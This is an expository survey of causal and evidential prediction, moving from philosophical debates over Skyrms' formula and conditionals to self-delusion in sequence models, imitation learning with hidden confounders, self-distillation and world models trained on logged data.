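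An agent could also have such information in advance. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) imagine that a fair coin is spinning in the air and an oracle you trust tells you it will land heads. The expected chance of winning a bet on heads is 50%, but you might think your credence that you would win should be close to 100%.

Elstein and Williams nevertheless oppose an exception for inadmissible information, because it would rule out a common way of testing hypotheses about the past. After an explosion, investigators might ask how likely the explosion would have been if a certain chemical had been present. If it would have been very unlikely, that is evidence against the chemical's presence. But the investigators already know that the explosion happened, so the exception would forbid them to use the chances. Elstein and Williams leave the oracle case unsolved.

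Their argument does not show that a gambler should ignore the oracle. Investigators set aside their knowledge of the explosion to see what the hypothesis would have led them to expect, but someone deciding whether to bet has no such reason to set aside what she knows. Elstein and Williams already let the time at which one takes the chances depend on the purpose of the supposition, and they could let the evidence one uses depend on it too.

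Lewis called cases of apparent foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Schwarz explains why they are difficult for Lewis's own formula, which uses P(X | A, K). The formula gives 60% for the optimist, which is right, but 100% for the cat, which is wrong. Imaging gives 67% for the cat if worlds where the cat was in room 2 keep their probability. But imaging also needs a rule for dividing the probability of worlds where the supposition is false. If that rule uses the chances before the toss, imaging gives 1/2 for Morgenbesser's coin.

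### The triviality arguments

Skyrms' formula gives a value for P_A(X), and according to the Ramsey Test, this value is the probability that "if A were done, X would follow" is true. Several philosophers have argued that the formula and the test can hold together only in trivial cases, such as when every conditional chance is 0 or 1. Their proofs adapt Lewis's 1976 proof against a similar claim about conditionals like "if Jim invests, he will make money".

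Leitgeb's proof uses a single possible world. Let w be a world in which nobody tosses a certain fair coin, and suppose you have positive credence that w is the actual world. Let A be the proposition that someone tosses the coin, and X the proposition that it lands heads. Assume A → X is either true or false in w.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(w and A → X) = P(w) × P(A → X | w).
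2. If you learned that w was actual, your credence in A → X would become P(A → X | w). By the Ramsey Test and Skyrms' formula, this must equal the expected chance of X given A.
3. You would then be certain of w, so the only chance left in the average would be the one that holds in w, written ch_w(X|A). Therefore P(w and A → X) = P(w) × ch_w(X|A).
4. If A → X is true in w, the left-hand side equals P(w), so the chance must be 1. If A → X is false in w, the left-hand side is 0, so the chance must be 0.

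But the coin is fair, so the chance is 1/2. The two claims therefore cannot both hold for every credence function unless you rule out all worlds with intermediate chances.

Leitgeb keeps Skyrms' formula as a measure of how acceptable a conditional is, but denies that a conditional's acceptability always equals the probability that it is true. He proposes that "if A were done, X would follow" is true when the conditional chance of X given A is very high. You should then be certain that "if someone tossed this coin, it would land heads" is false, even though its acceptability is 50%.

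Schwarz instead blames the use of Skyrms' formula in the second step. Someone who is certain that w is actual knows everything about w, and so almost certainly has inadmissible information. On this diagnosis, the argument shows that Skyrms' Thesis needs a restriction, but it does not refute the claim that the probability of a conditional equals the probability of its consequent under the supposition.

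Nobody tosses the coin in w, so this reply requires the extra information to be a fact about how the coin would have landed. Lewis showed in 1976 that one can consistently equate the two probabilities if such facts exist. But Schwarz finds no good explanation of why knowing that the coin is fair should then make you 50% confident in a fact that is logically independent of the chances.

In a 2012 article, Williams started from credences based on no evidence except the relevant chances. Skyrms' formula and the Ramsey Test make your credence in A → X equal to ch(X|A). Lewis's Principal Principle makes it equal to the chance that A → X is true, so the two chances must be the same. Lewis's 1976 proof then implies that ch(X|A) = ch(X), so a match would be no more likely to light if struck than it is to light at all.

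The proof also assumes that chances can change by conditioning on what happens. Schwarz shows that this assumption contradicts the Principal Principle even without Skyrms' formula or the Ramsey Test. The principle requires the true chance function to give probability 1 to the hypothesis that it is true. Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so a later chance function would still give probability 1 to the hypothesis that the earlier one was true.

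Schwarz therefore takes Williams's result to be an argument against the Principal Principle. He replaces it with the New Principle, which Lewis and Ned Hall proposed in 1994. The New Principle conditions each chance function on the hypothesis that it is the true one. If f stands for a possible chance function, Skyrms' formula becomes

P_A(X) = Σ f(X | A, f is the chance function) × P(f is the chance function).

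Williams suggested keeping the old principle but restricting conditioning to the chances of facts that are not about chance. Schwarz replies that one could then also make an exception for the chances of conditionals.

Rachael Briggs gave a similar proof against Kaufmann's Thesis, which gives certain conditionals the probability that Lewis's formula assigns to X under the supposition of A. For an agent who is certain of one dependency hypothesis, this probability is P(X|A). Briggs considers what happens if the agent learns X or learns that X is false, and again derives that A makes no difference to X. Schwarz objects that an agent who has learned X has inadmissible information, and Lewis's formula was already unreliable in such cases. Using the agent's credences before it had any evidence would not solve the problem, because that would give the cat only a 2% probability of survival.

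Elstein and Williams argue that if Skyrms' formula and the probabilities of conditionals conflict, an agent should base its predictions on the chances. In their example, the devil offers you a game with a fair coin. If it lands heads on every one of a huge number of flips, you go to hell. Otherwise, you get a small prize. On some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's, "if I played, the coin would not land heads every time" is true in worlds where you do not play, because such a run would be so remarkable. If you accepted such a theory and were certain that you would not play, you would give hell no weight, however terrible it was. Skyrms' formula gives hell a weight equal to its small chance, so a terrible enough hell would outweigh the prize.

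### Schultheis's version of the thesis

Schultheis (2023) gives another triviality proof in *Counterfactual Probability*, which she takes to refute Skyrms' Thesis as it stands. Suppose you think a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. Your credence in "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" should then be 45%. If you learn that this conditional is true, your credence in it becomes 100%. The thesis allows this only if you are certain that the chance of heads is 100%, which you had already ruled out.

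Her solution is that the meaning of a conditional depends on what the speaker holds fixed when evaluating it. Someone asking what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy might hold fixed what she knows about events before the shooting, but not that Kennedy had a funeral. Let E be all of the agent's evidence, let E⁻ be the part she holds fixed, and let π be a possible chance function at the beginning of the world. Schultheis replaces Skyrms' Thesis with

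P(A → X | E, π is the initial chance function) = π(X | A, E⁻),

where P is a reasonable credence function from before the agent had any evidence. If you learned the conditional, the information you held fixed could change, and the same words could then express a different proposition. Her triviality proof therefore no longer works.

She derives this principle from a version of Stalnaker's Thesis, which, like Adams' Thesis, equates credence in "if A, then X" with P(X|A). Lewis's proof refutes the thesis in its general form, so her version requires the conditional and the credences to belong to the same context. Suppose that at noon you are deciding whether to enter a lottery in which you know each of the 100 tickets has a 1% chance of winning.

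- By the Principal Principle, your credence at noon that you will win, given that you buy a ticket, is 1%.
- By her version of Stalnaker's Thesis, your credence at noon in "if I buy a ticket, I will win" is also 1%.
- You do not buy one, and later consider "if I had bought a ticket, I would have won". According to Schultheis, this expresses the same proposition as the earlier conditional if you now hold fixed exactly what you knew at noon.
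- What you have learned since noon should not affect your credence in that proposition, so it is still 1%.

The last step assumes what Schultheis calls Independence, the principle that evidence you do not hold fixed should not affect your credence in the conditional. In a simplified model, she proves this for evidence that implies A is false, such as the evidence that you did not buy a ticket. She leaves a more general proof to future work.

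Schultheis suggests using the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's account as a guide to what people hold fixed. On that account, what they hold fixed includes later facts that do not causally depend on A. With this addition, Schultheis's principle gives the right answer for Morgenbesser's coin. The toss does not depend on whether you bet, so you hold fixed that it landed heads, and the probability of winning is 1. The cat case remains a problem. If you hold the cat's survival fixed, the principle gives 100%, and if you do not, it gives 2%. Independence fails in the second case, because learning that the cat survived should raise your credence that it would have survived in room 2.

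The principle also has trouble with hidden factors. Schultheis lets the agent hold fixed only facts she knows, so a woman who does not know whether she has the smoking gene cannot hold that fact fixed. If the initial chances given her evidence match the figures used earlier, her predicted risk of cancer if she smokes is 45.3%, the same as the evidential prediction. To get 32%, she would have to average the risks with and without the gene, as Skyrms' formula does.

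## Sequence models that treat their own outputs as evidence

A woman who predicts her own cancer risk from the records of other smokers relies on a correlation that other people's choices produced. A machine-learning model can make the same mistake when it predicts the results of its own outputs. The mistake is easier to show in the model's case because engineers know what produces the model's actions.

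The models in question are sequence models, which learn to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are the best-known kind. Engineers can also train a sequence model on records of an expert at work, such as a driver steering a car or a person guiding a robot arm. In these records the expert's actions alternate with observations of what happened. Write a_t for the action at step t and o_t for the observation that follows it. The trained model estimates

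P(a_{t+1} | a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t),

the probability of the expert's next action given everything recorded so far.

A simple program can turn this predictor into an agent. The program draws an action at random according to the predicted probabilities, carries it out, adds the action and the resulting observation to the record, and then gets the next prediction from the model. Even if the predictions are good, the agent may not behave like the expert, because the actions in the record now come from the model, which handles them as if the expert had chosen them.

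Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, showed that such an agent can go badly wrong if it does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, explained the problem for modern sequence models and called it self-delusion, which means that a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden factor.

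### The prize-or-frog problem

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells an expert which box holds the prize, and the expert always opens that box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, and it always is.

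When the model chooses instead, it favors neither box, so the program picks one at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the record. The model again predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2, but the correct probability is 1/2.

Let θ be the location of the prize. The model's prediction is

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1,

because in the expert's records the choice of a box always reveals where the prize is. If we treat the choice as an intervention, the prediction becomes

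P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | do(a)) = 1/2,

where P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

The two possible locations serve as chance hypotheses. If the prize is in box 1, the chance of finding it by opening box 1 is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The condition P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) then has the form of Chance Independence, and Skyrms' formula gives the second prediction.

The model's choice came from a random draw that had no connection with the prize, so it was clearly independent of the prize, whereas it is debatable whether the woman in the smoking example chooses independently of her genes. Over many games the model would find the prize half the time, so 1/2 is correct both as a forecast and as a measure of what opening the box achieves.

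One still has to know that the prize was in place before the choice. If a helper instead waited until someone opened a box and then put the prize in it, the records would be the same, but the model would be correct to predict the prize every time. As Ortega and colleagues point out, predicting the result of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure as well as the probabilities.

### An unreliable expert and unreliable boxes

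Ortega and colleagues note that the problem also arises with an imperfect expert, but they leave the calculation to the reader. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from their report.

Suppose the game has many rounds and one box is the right one throughout. The expert picks the right box with probability 0.9 in each round. The right box pays out with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2. After the model's first pick, it forecasts a payout with probability

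0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

This is the expert's success rate. The model's own is 50%, since it picked at random.

Suppose the box pays nothing. The expert is nine times as likely to pick a box if it is the right one, so a model that conditions on its own pick multiplies the odds that this box is right by 9. The failure divides the odds by 4, because the wrong box is four times as likely to fail. The odds rise from 1 to 9/4, which is a probability of 69%. A round in which the box failed has therefore made the model more confident in it. The failure is the only real evidence, so the correct odds are 1/4, or 20%.

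If the model picks the same box again and it fails again, the odds go up by another factor of 9/4:

| Picks of the same box, all failures | Probability that it is the right box, treating picks as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.1% |

These conclusions would be sensible about the expert, because someone who knows which box is right and keeps opening the same one despite repeated failures has probably just been unlucky. The model applies the same reasoning to its own choices, so after the first failure it picks the same box again with probability 65%, rather than the 26% that correct credences would give.

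The model may never recover once it is nearly certain of the wrong box. It then picks that box in 90% of rounds and the other in 10%, so its own picks add an average of 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, to the log odds of the wrong box per round, while the outcomes subtract an average of only 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83. The same calculation with other figures shows that the model can get stuck this way whenever the expert picks the right box more often than the right box pays. A better expert makes the problem worse, because the model treats its own picks as stronger evidence.

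### Intervening on past actions

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues derive is to treat past observations as evidence and past actions as interventions. The next action should come from the distribution

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1), o_1, ..., do(a_t), o_t).

If θ stays the same throughout, the probability of θ given this history is proportional to P(θ) times the product of P(o | θ, a) over all past rounds. Ordinary conditioning also multiplies by P(a | θ) for every round, which is the factor of 9 in the example.

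Under this rule, the model still has to take its own actions into account, because a failure counts against box 1 only if the model opened box 1. Ortega and Braun explain this with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to generate an artificial data set. She would never treat the artificial data as new evidence. But if the source of the original data produces a second batch in response to her artificial data, she has to take her own data into account to interpret that response.

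A simple way to follow the rule is to draw a value of θ at random, according to its current probability, and then act as the expert would if that value were correct. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method of choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Ortega and Braun reached the same method by imagining a designer who could build the right agent for any given world but does not know which world is actual. They looked for the single agent whose behaviour differs least, on average, from that of the right one. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If one treats the agent's past actions as interventions, the resulting agent follows the sampling method above, which they called the Bayesian control rule.

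The rule does not always produce the best behaviour. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, stress that it solves a different problem from the usual one of maximising expected reward. In the game with unreliable boxes, an agent that knew the right box could open it every time and win 80% of rounds. An agent that follows the rule wins 74%, because it copies the expert's mistakes along with the expert's knowledge.

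Both groups compared the two ways of handling past actions in small simulations. Ortega and Braun used two possible worlds. The agent suited to one of them outputs a 1 in 90% of rounds and observes a 1 in 60%, and the agent suited to the other does the same with 0s. An agent that conditioned on its own outputs sometimes settled on the wrong world, while an agent that followed the control rule always found the right one. The comparison of picks and outcomes would lead one to expect this, since outputs that are 90% reliable outweigh observations that are only 60% reliable.

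Ortega and colleagues used a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine whose best lever pays with probability 0.75 and whose other levers pay with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The report shows three runs of twenty rounds for each of two methods, computed from the exact probabilities, not with a trained network. When the agent treated its own pulls as evidence of which lever was best, two of the three runs settled on a bad lever. In one, it pulled lever 3 in every round but one, although it won only five of the twenty rounds. When the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers at first, and in all three runs it chose the best one in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

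### Conditioning on success

Engineers sometimes label each record with its outcome, then use a sequence model to predict the action given that the outcome will be good. Ortega and colleagues argue that this repeats the error of imitation, because the user has chosen the desired outcome and nobody has observed it. A model that conditions on this outcome infers the hidden factor as if the outcome had been observed.

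An example with invented figures shows the effect. Drivers can reach a town by a bridge or a longer road. The bridge is open on half of all days, and drivers who try it always arrive on time when it is open and late when it is closed. The longer road gets them there on time 60% of the time. Experienced drivers know each morning whether the bridge is open, and they take it exactly when it is open. The model is not given this information.

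In the records, a driver crosses the bridge and arrives on time on half of all days, and takes the long road and arrives on time on another 30%. When asked only to imitate the driver, the model chooses the bridge half the time and arrives on time on 55% of days. When asked for an action that goes with arriving on time, it chooses the bridge with probability 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. This in effect treats the user's wish to be punctual as evidence that the bridge is open, and the success rate falls to 54%. Always taking the long road would succeed 60% of the time.

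### When the error disappears

As with smoking and the gene, the error disappears if the model can see the hidden factor, or if that factor never influenced the expert's choices. It nearly disappears when the observations quickly reveal the factor. For example, a driving model can infer little more about fog from its own speed if its cameras already show the fog clearly.

More training data or a larger network does not help, because the model's predictions about the expert are already correct. The error comes from using them for an agent who knows less than the expert did.

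*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there is ice, even if they can't see it. A self-driving car trained to imitate these drivers might infer from its own high speed that the road is not icy. Vuorio and colleagues expect this error to be large when the expert's actions are predictable and the environment is noisy, and small when most of the evidence about the hidden factor comes from the environment.

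Vuorio and colleagues also tested trained networks. In the five-armed bandit, with 100 rounds per game, a network trained to imitate the expert closely matched the behaviour predicted for an agent that conditions on its own actions, and it did much worse than the expert. They then used three simulated control tasks. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft whose left and right engines may have been swapped, and only the expert knows whether they were. In the other two, a simulated animal has to run at a certain speed or to a certain place, and the expert knows the target exactly while the imitator gets only a noisy hint. Plain imitation failed in all three tasks, whereas an otherwise identical network that could see the hidden factor did well. The researchers had added noise to the environments so that the expert's actions would be the better evidence. The results therefore show that trained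 networks can make the error, but not how often they would make it in tasks that weren't designed to produce it.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

If all the training data comes from the expert, the model cannot learn how its own actions differ from the expert's. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows θ watches.

At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction, which the program carries out. The expert then reveals what he would have done in the same position, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(expert's action). The program uses the expert's action only to compute the penalty, so the game continues from the model's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the penalty depends on an action that nobody performs. For observations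 they use factual teaching, in which the model predicts what will happen and the penalty depends on what does happen.

Suppose that the model's first pick in the game with unreliable boxes has just failed. The model picked without knowing θ, so its box is the right one in only 20% of the training games where this happens. The expert therefore names the model's box in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, of these games. The model must predict 26% to minimise its average penalty, and the intervention rule gives the same figure. A model trained only on the expert's own games would predict 65%.

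Ortega and colleagues prove this in general. The average penalty for an action is smallest when

P(a_t | a_1, o_1, ..., a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) = Q(a_t | do(a_1), o_1, ..., do(a_{t−1}), o_{t−1}),

where P is the model's prediction and Q gives the true probabilities for the expert and the environment. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer. It also requires that training signals do not pass backwards through the randomly drawn action, which would undo its status as an intervention.

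The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert also corrects a learner in situations the learner has reached by itself. DAgger was meant to prepare the learner for situations that are rare in the expert's records. That benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when there is a hidden factor, the corrections are necessary however good the predictions are. When Vuorio and colleagues tried DAgger on their three control tasks, it quickly performed almost as well as the network that was given the hidden factor.

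When an expert is expensive to consult or no longer available, Vuorio and colleagues let the agent explore the environment and learn to estimate the hidden factor only from how the environment responds. They then use the estimates to interpret stored records of the expert. This method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. Later work has dropped some of the simplifying assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, allows hidden factors that change over time and that even the expert only partly knows.

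Since then, developers of language models have adopted a training method with nearly the same structure, called on-policy self-distillation. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes how it works. The model writes an answer, and a second copy of the same model, which can also see something like a reference solution, acts as the teacher. At each token (a word or part of a word), the first copy learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the next one. *VASPO* (2026) gives the loss as an average over the whole answer of

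D(q_t ‖ p_t),

where p_t is the student's prediction from the text so far, q_t is the teacher's prediction from the same text and the extra information, and D is a measure of the difference between them.

If D is the KL divergence, the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the extra information might have been. The student wrote its text without seeing this information, so its own words are no evidence about it, and the average has the weights that the intervention rule requires. The weights are right only if the extra information fully reveals the hidden factor. Otherwise the teacher, too, may treat the student's words as evidence about that factor. Developers use the method for other reasons, mainly because it gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a larger model as a teacher.

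Self-distillation and counterfactual teaching share a weakness. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, calls it the imitation gap. A student that copies a better-informed teacher can end up with a poor policy, because it averages over information that only the teacher has. Suppose a player in the prize-or-frog game could look inside a box before choosing. The expert already knows where the prize is and never looks, so the student learns not to look either. Its forecasts are correct, but it wins only half its games.

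### Training on the results of one's own actions

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. He buys before it rises and sells before it falls, so he always makes a profit. A model that learns from his trades but lacks his information will trade at random and still expect to profit every time. The researchers found that a model can correct this error without an expert by training further on records of its own actions and their results.

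Their argument for the correction is short. Let o be the information that only the expert has, π(a|o) the probability that he takes action a when he has it, and τ(s|a,o) the probability that a then leads to the result s. A model trained on his records predicts s with probability

Σ τ(s|a,o) × P(o) × π(a|o) / P(a).

This is the evidential prediction, in the same form as for smokers and cancer. When the model acts for itself, its actions are independent of o, so the result s follows its action a with a frequency of

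Σ τ(s|a,o) × P(o).

This is the expected-chance prediction. A model trained on these new records will learn it by predicting them well. Nobody needs to know what o was, as long as o varies independently of what the model does.

The new records must replace the old ones, or the model must be able to tell the two apart. If half of the records in the prize-or-frog game came from the expert and half from the model, with no indication of which were which, the model would learn to expect the prize 75% of the time, which is wrong for both players. The results must also come from the real environment. A language model can write both the action and its result, for example by opening a box and then describing the prize inside, and training on such records would strengthen the error. Ortega and colleagues had raised a similar concern about models that learn from web pages written by earlier models.

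Douglas and colleagues define the size of the delusion as the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the policy of a model that cannot see the hidden state s:

λ(p) = D_KL(p(a|s) ‖ p(a)).

For the stock trader this is ln 2, or 0.69, because he always knows what to do and the model gives each action a probability of 1/2. The definition measures how strongly the hidden state influences the expert's actions, but not whether the state also affects the results, so it can be large even when the model's forecasts are accurate. In their experiment they measured the divergence between the model's forecast of success and the correct forecast, which is closer to the error itself.

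The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches that started in random positions. The player flipped one switch per turn, and the lock opened when all the switches matched a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. The model, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), could learn the first ten digits but not the last five.

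In a simpler version with three unknown digits, the trained model flipped the last three switches one after another and then predicted with nearly 100% confidence that the lock would open. An expert who had flipped those switches would have opened it, but the model had tried only four of the eight combinations. The first three had failed, so the fourth had a one in five chance of working.

In the full version, the measure of delusion was 1.39 after training on the experts' games. Further training on games that the model had played itself, with failures marked as failures, reduced it to 0.18. The model's forecasts became more accurate, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who flips each of the last five switches at most once can try no more than 6 of the 32 combinations, or 19%, so the model doesn't seem to have searched much beyond this before or after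 the further training. Training on the experts' games was still useful, since a model that learned only from random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which the hidden factor is the skill of whoever is acting. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a heart win twice as often as those who start with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. A model trained on these players and asked to win therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, even though after a first diamond it would choose two more and be certain to win. The error arises because the model predicts its own later moves as if a weaker player would make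 them.

Retraining a model on its own winning games also corrects this, but more slowly. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy, provided that the original players sometimes tried every action. They then trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to win, and retrained it twice on games it had played against a random opponent. When it moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. Their measure of the mismatch between the model's policy and its predictions did not fall steadily, but the proof guarantees a steady fall only in the long run.

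### Evidence from language models

Both research groups had language models in mind. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imaginary fast-food chatbot. A customer asks what is on the menu, the chatbot offers cheeseburgers, and the customer replies that there are only tacos. The chatbot agrees, but goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a name in ordinary text is good evidence of authorship. Once the guess is part of the text, the model may therefore treat it as established and build on it.

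To avoid this, a language model would need to treat a word it generated differently from the same word typed by a user. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the two as different symbols. With a vocabulary of only two words, there would be 64 possible three-word histories instead of 8, and the model would have to learn the right response to each.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models give too much weight to what they have already written. The closest to the bandit experiments is *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which gave models a history of randomly chosen actions and their rewards. The models tended to repeat the most frequent action in the history, even when its rewards were low. A self-deluding model would do this because it treats past actions as an expert's, and an expert's most frequent choice is usually a good one. But a model that merely copies repeated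 text would do it too. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own actions and rewards, reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models choosing between two equally good options nearly always began with the same one and often stayed with it. But they stayed after early wins, which are real evidence, so self-delusion is not the only possible explanation for this result either.

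Other experiments varied how much models could see of their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their answers in 17.2% of cases when their first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. Keeping a visible answer need not be a mistake, because it may be the result of a calculation that the model would otherwise have to repeat. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model to check 150 real conversations for places where a chatbot had relied too heavily on its past replies, and found this in about 14% of turns. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), models are on average less likely to answer correctly when they can see their own earlier replies. Those replies may reflect an outdated understanding of the task,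 though an outdated summary written by someone else could mislead a model in the same way.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the share of errors in a model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Models made more new errors when their earlier answers contained more errors, and larger models did no better. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect went away when the models reasoned at length before answering. The effect resembles the card game problem more than the boxes problem, because earlier answers full of mistakes are evidence of a careless writer rather than of a hidden fact about the world.

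*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that would miss self-delusion. The test measures whether a model's initial opinion predicts which way that opinion will shift as the model reasons. For a rational reasoner it should not, but the models tended to become more confident in their initial opinions. A model in the prize-or-frog game would pass this test. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for box 1, and moves to 1 if it picks that box and to 0 if it picks the other. The average is still 1/2, so the direction of the shift is unpredictable. As long as a model draws its actions according to its own probabilities, self-delusion makes it overconfident, but not in a predictable direction.

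None of these measurements separates self-delusion from copying, legitimate reliance on earlier work, or the ordinary effect of misleading text. An experimenter could separate them by showing a model the same action twice, once as the choice of someone who knew the hidden fact and once as the model's own random pick, and asking about the hidden fact each time before revealing any result. A model that handled its own actions correctly would change its answer only in the first case.

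## World models trained on records of other agents' actions

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and an action. An agent can plan by comparing the model's predictions for several actions. Engineers often train world models on logged data, which are records of what an earlier decision-maker did and what followed. This decision-maker, or demonstrator, might be another program or a person guiding a robot arm.

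Developers usually judge a world model by its prediction error on held-out records. A low error shows that the model can predict what follows the demonstrator's actions, but not what would follow if a new agent chose the same actions for its own reasons. If the demonstrator knew something that the records leave out, the demonstrator's actions carry information that the new agent's actions lack. The same problem causes delusions in sequence models, but a world model can mislead a planner before anyone has acted on its predictions.

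### Two worlds with the same records

Yu (2026) proves the point with two imaginary worlds in the preprint *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. In both worlds, only the demonstrator can see the toss of a fair coin, Z, and he always sets his action A equal to Z. The outcome Y equals A in the first world and Z in the second.

Suppose a worker stands beside a gate and can see a warning light that is on half the time. He presses a button when the light is on and not otherwise. In one possible world, the button opens the gate. In another, the button is not connected to anything, and whatever switches on the light also opens the gate. The records include the button presses and gate openings but not the state of the light.

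| Probability that the gate opens | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| In the records, when the worker pressed | 100% | 100% |
| In the records, when he did not press | 0% | 0% |
| If a new agent presses, do(A = 1) | 100% | 50% |
| If a new agent does not press, do(A = 0) | 0% | 50% |

A model that predicts the gate will open exactly when someone presses the button has zero error on the worker's records in both worlds, no matter how many new records are tested. It is also right about a new agent in the first world, but in the second it estimates the button's effect at 100 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

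The two worlds produce the same records, so using a larger network or collecting more records of this kind won't help distinguish them. Any method that uses only the records must give the same forecast for pressing in both worlds. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 75%, which is 25 points too low in the first world and 25 points too high in the second. The prize-or-frog game was ambiguous in the same way, because a helper who put the prize in whichever box someone opened would have left the same records.

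Yu uses the proof to assess a recent kind of robot controller called a world-action model. It first predicts the future and then infers which action goes with that future. Given unlimited data and perfect training, such a controller chooses each action a after a history h with probability

Σ p(y|h) × p(a|h,y) = p(a|h),

where the sum is over possible futures y. The right-hand side is how often the demonstrator chose a after h, so the controller does exactly what plain imitation would do. At the gate, it would predict an open gate half the time, infer that it should press, and so press at random. Yu accepts that predicting the future may make learning easier when data are limited. It adds no information about what the button does.

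### Actions that nobody tried

Records can also fail because the demonstrator never took some action. In Yu's separate construction for this case, the demonstrator always chooses action 0, which is worth 1/2. Action 1 is worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other, but the records are again identical in both worlds.

An agent that chooses action 1 with probability p falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and by p/2 in the second. For any p, the agent's shortfall is at least 1/4 in one of the two worlds. An imitator never tries action 1, so its shortfall in the first world is 1/2. A single trial of action 1 would show which world the agent is in.

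Yu proves this bound on losses only for missing actions, but the gate example gives the same losses if pressing carries a penalty. Suppose an open gate is worth 1 and each press subtracts 1/2. In the first world, pressing is worth 1/2 and not pressing is worth nothing. In the second, pressing is worth nothing on average and not pressing is worth 1/2. An agent that presses with probability p therefore loses (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second.

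Missing actions are easier to detect than a hidden factor. An engineer can count how often each action appears in the records and distrust the model's predictions for actions that never appear. At the gate, the worker pressed in half of the records, so the data look complete.

A hidden factor can also make experiments take longer. If a new agent presses the button at random moments and the gate stays shut even once, that shows the button does not work. Each time the gate opens, the odds that the button works only double, because the gate would have opened half the time anyway. Starting from even odds, ten presses that all open the gate bring the odds to 1,024 to 1.

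### When records are enough

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a preprint on robots that handle objects, set out conditions under which logged data do give the effect of an action. Let h be the recorded history, a the action and s′ the next state. The aim is to establish that

p(s′|h,a) = p(s′|h,do(a)).

The conditions are:

- **Consistency.** The recorded result of an action is the result it would have had if someone had set that action by intervention.
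- **Positivity.** The demonstrator had some chance of choosing a after h.
- **Modularity.** Setting the action from outside changes how the action comes about and nothing else about how the world works.
- **No hidden confounding of the action.** Given h, the demonstrator's choice is independent of what each possible action would lead to.

Missing actions violate positivity, and a hidden factor like the warning light violates the last condition. The left-hand side of the equation is the evidential prediction and the right-hand side is the expected-chance prediction, with the recorded history as the agent's evidence. The two predictions agree if p(k|h,a) = p(k|h), where k stands for the physical facts missing from the records, such as an object's weight. In that case, the demonstrator's action provides no information about k beyond what is in the history. The expected-chance prediction also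 assumes that the new agent knows nothing about k beyond h, but the agent's own inclinations could be further evidence.

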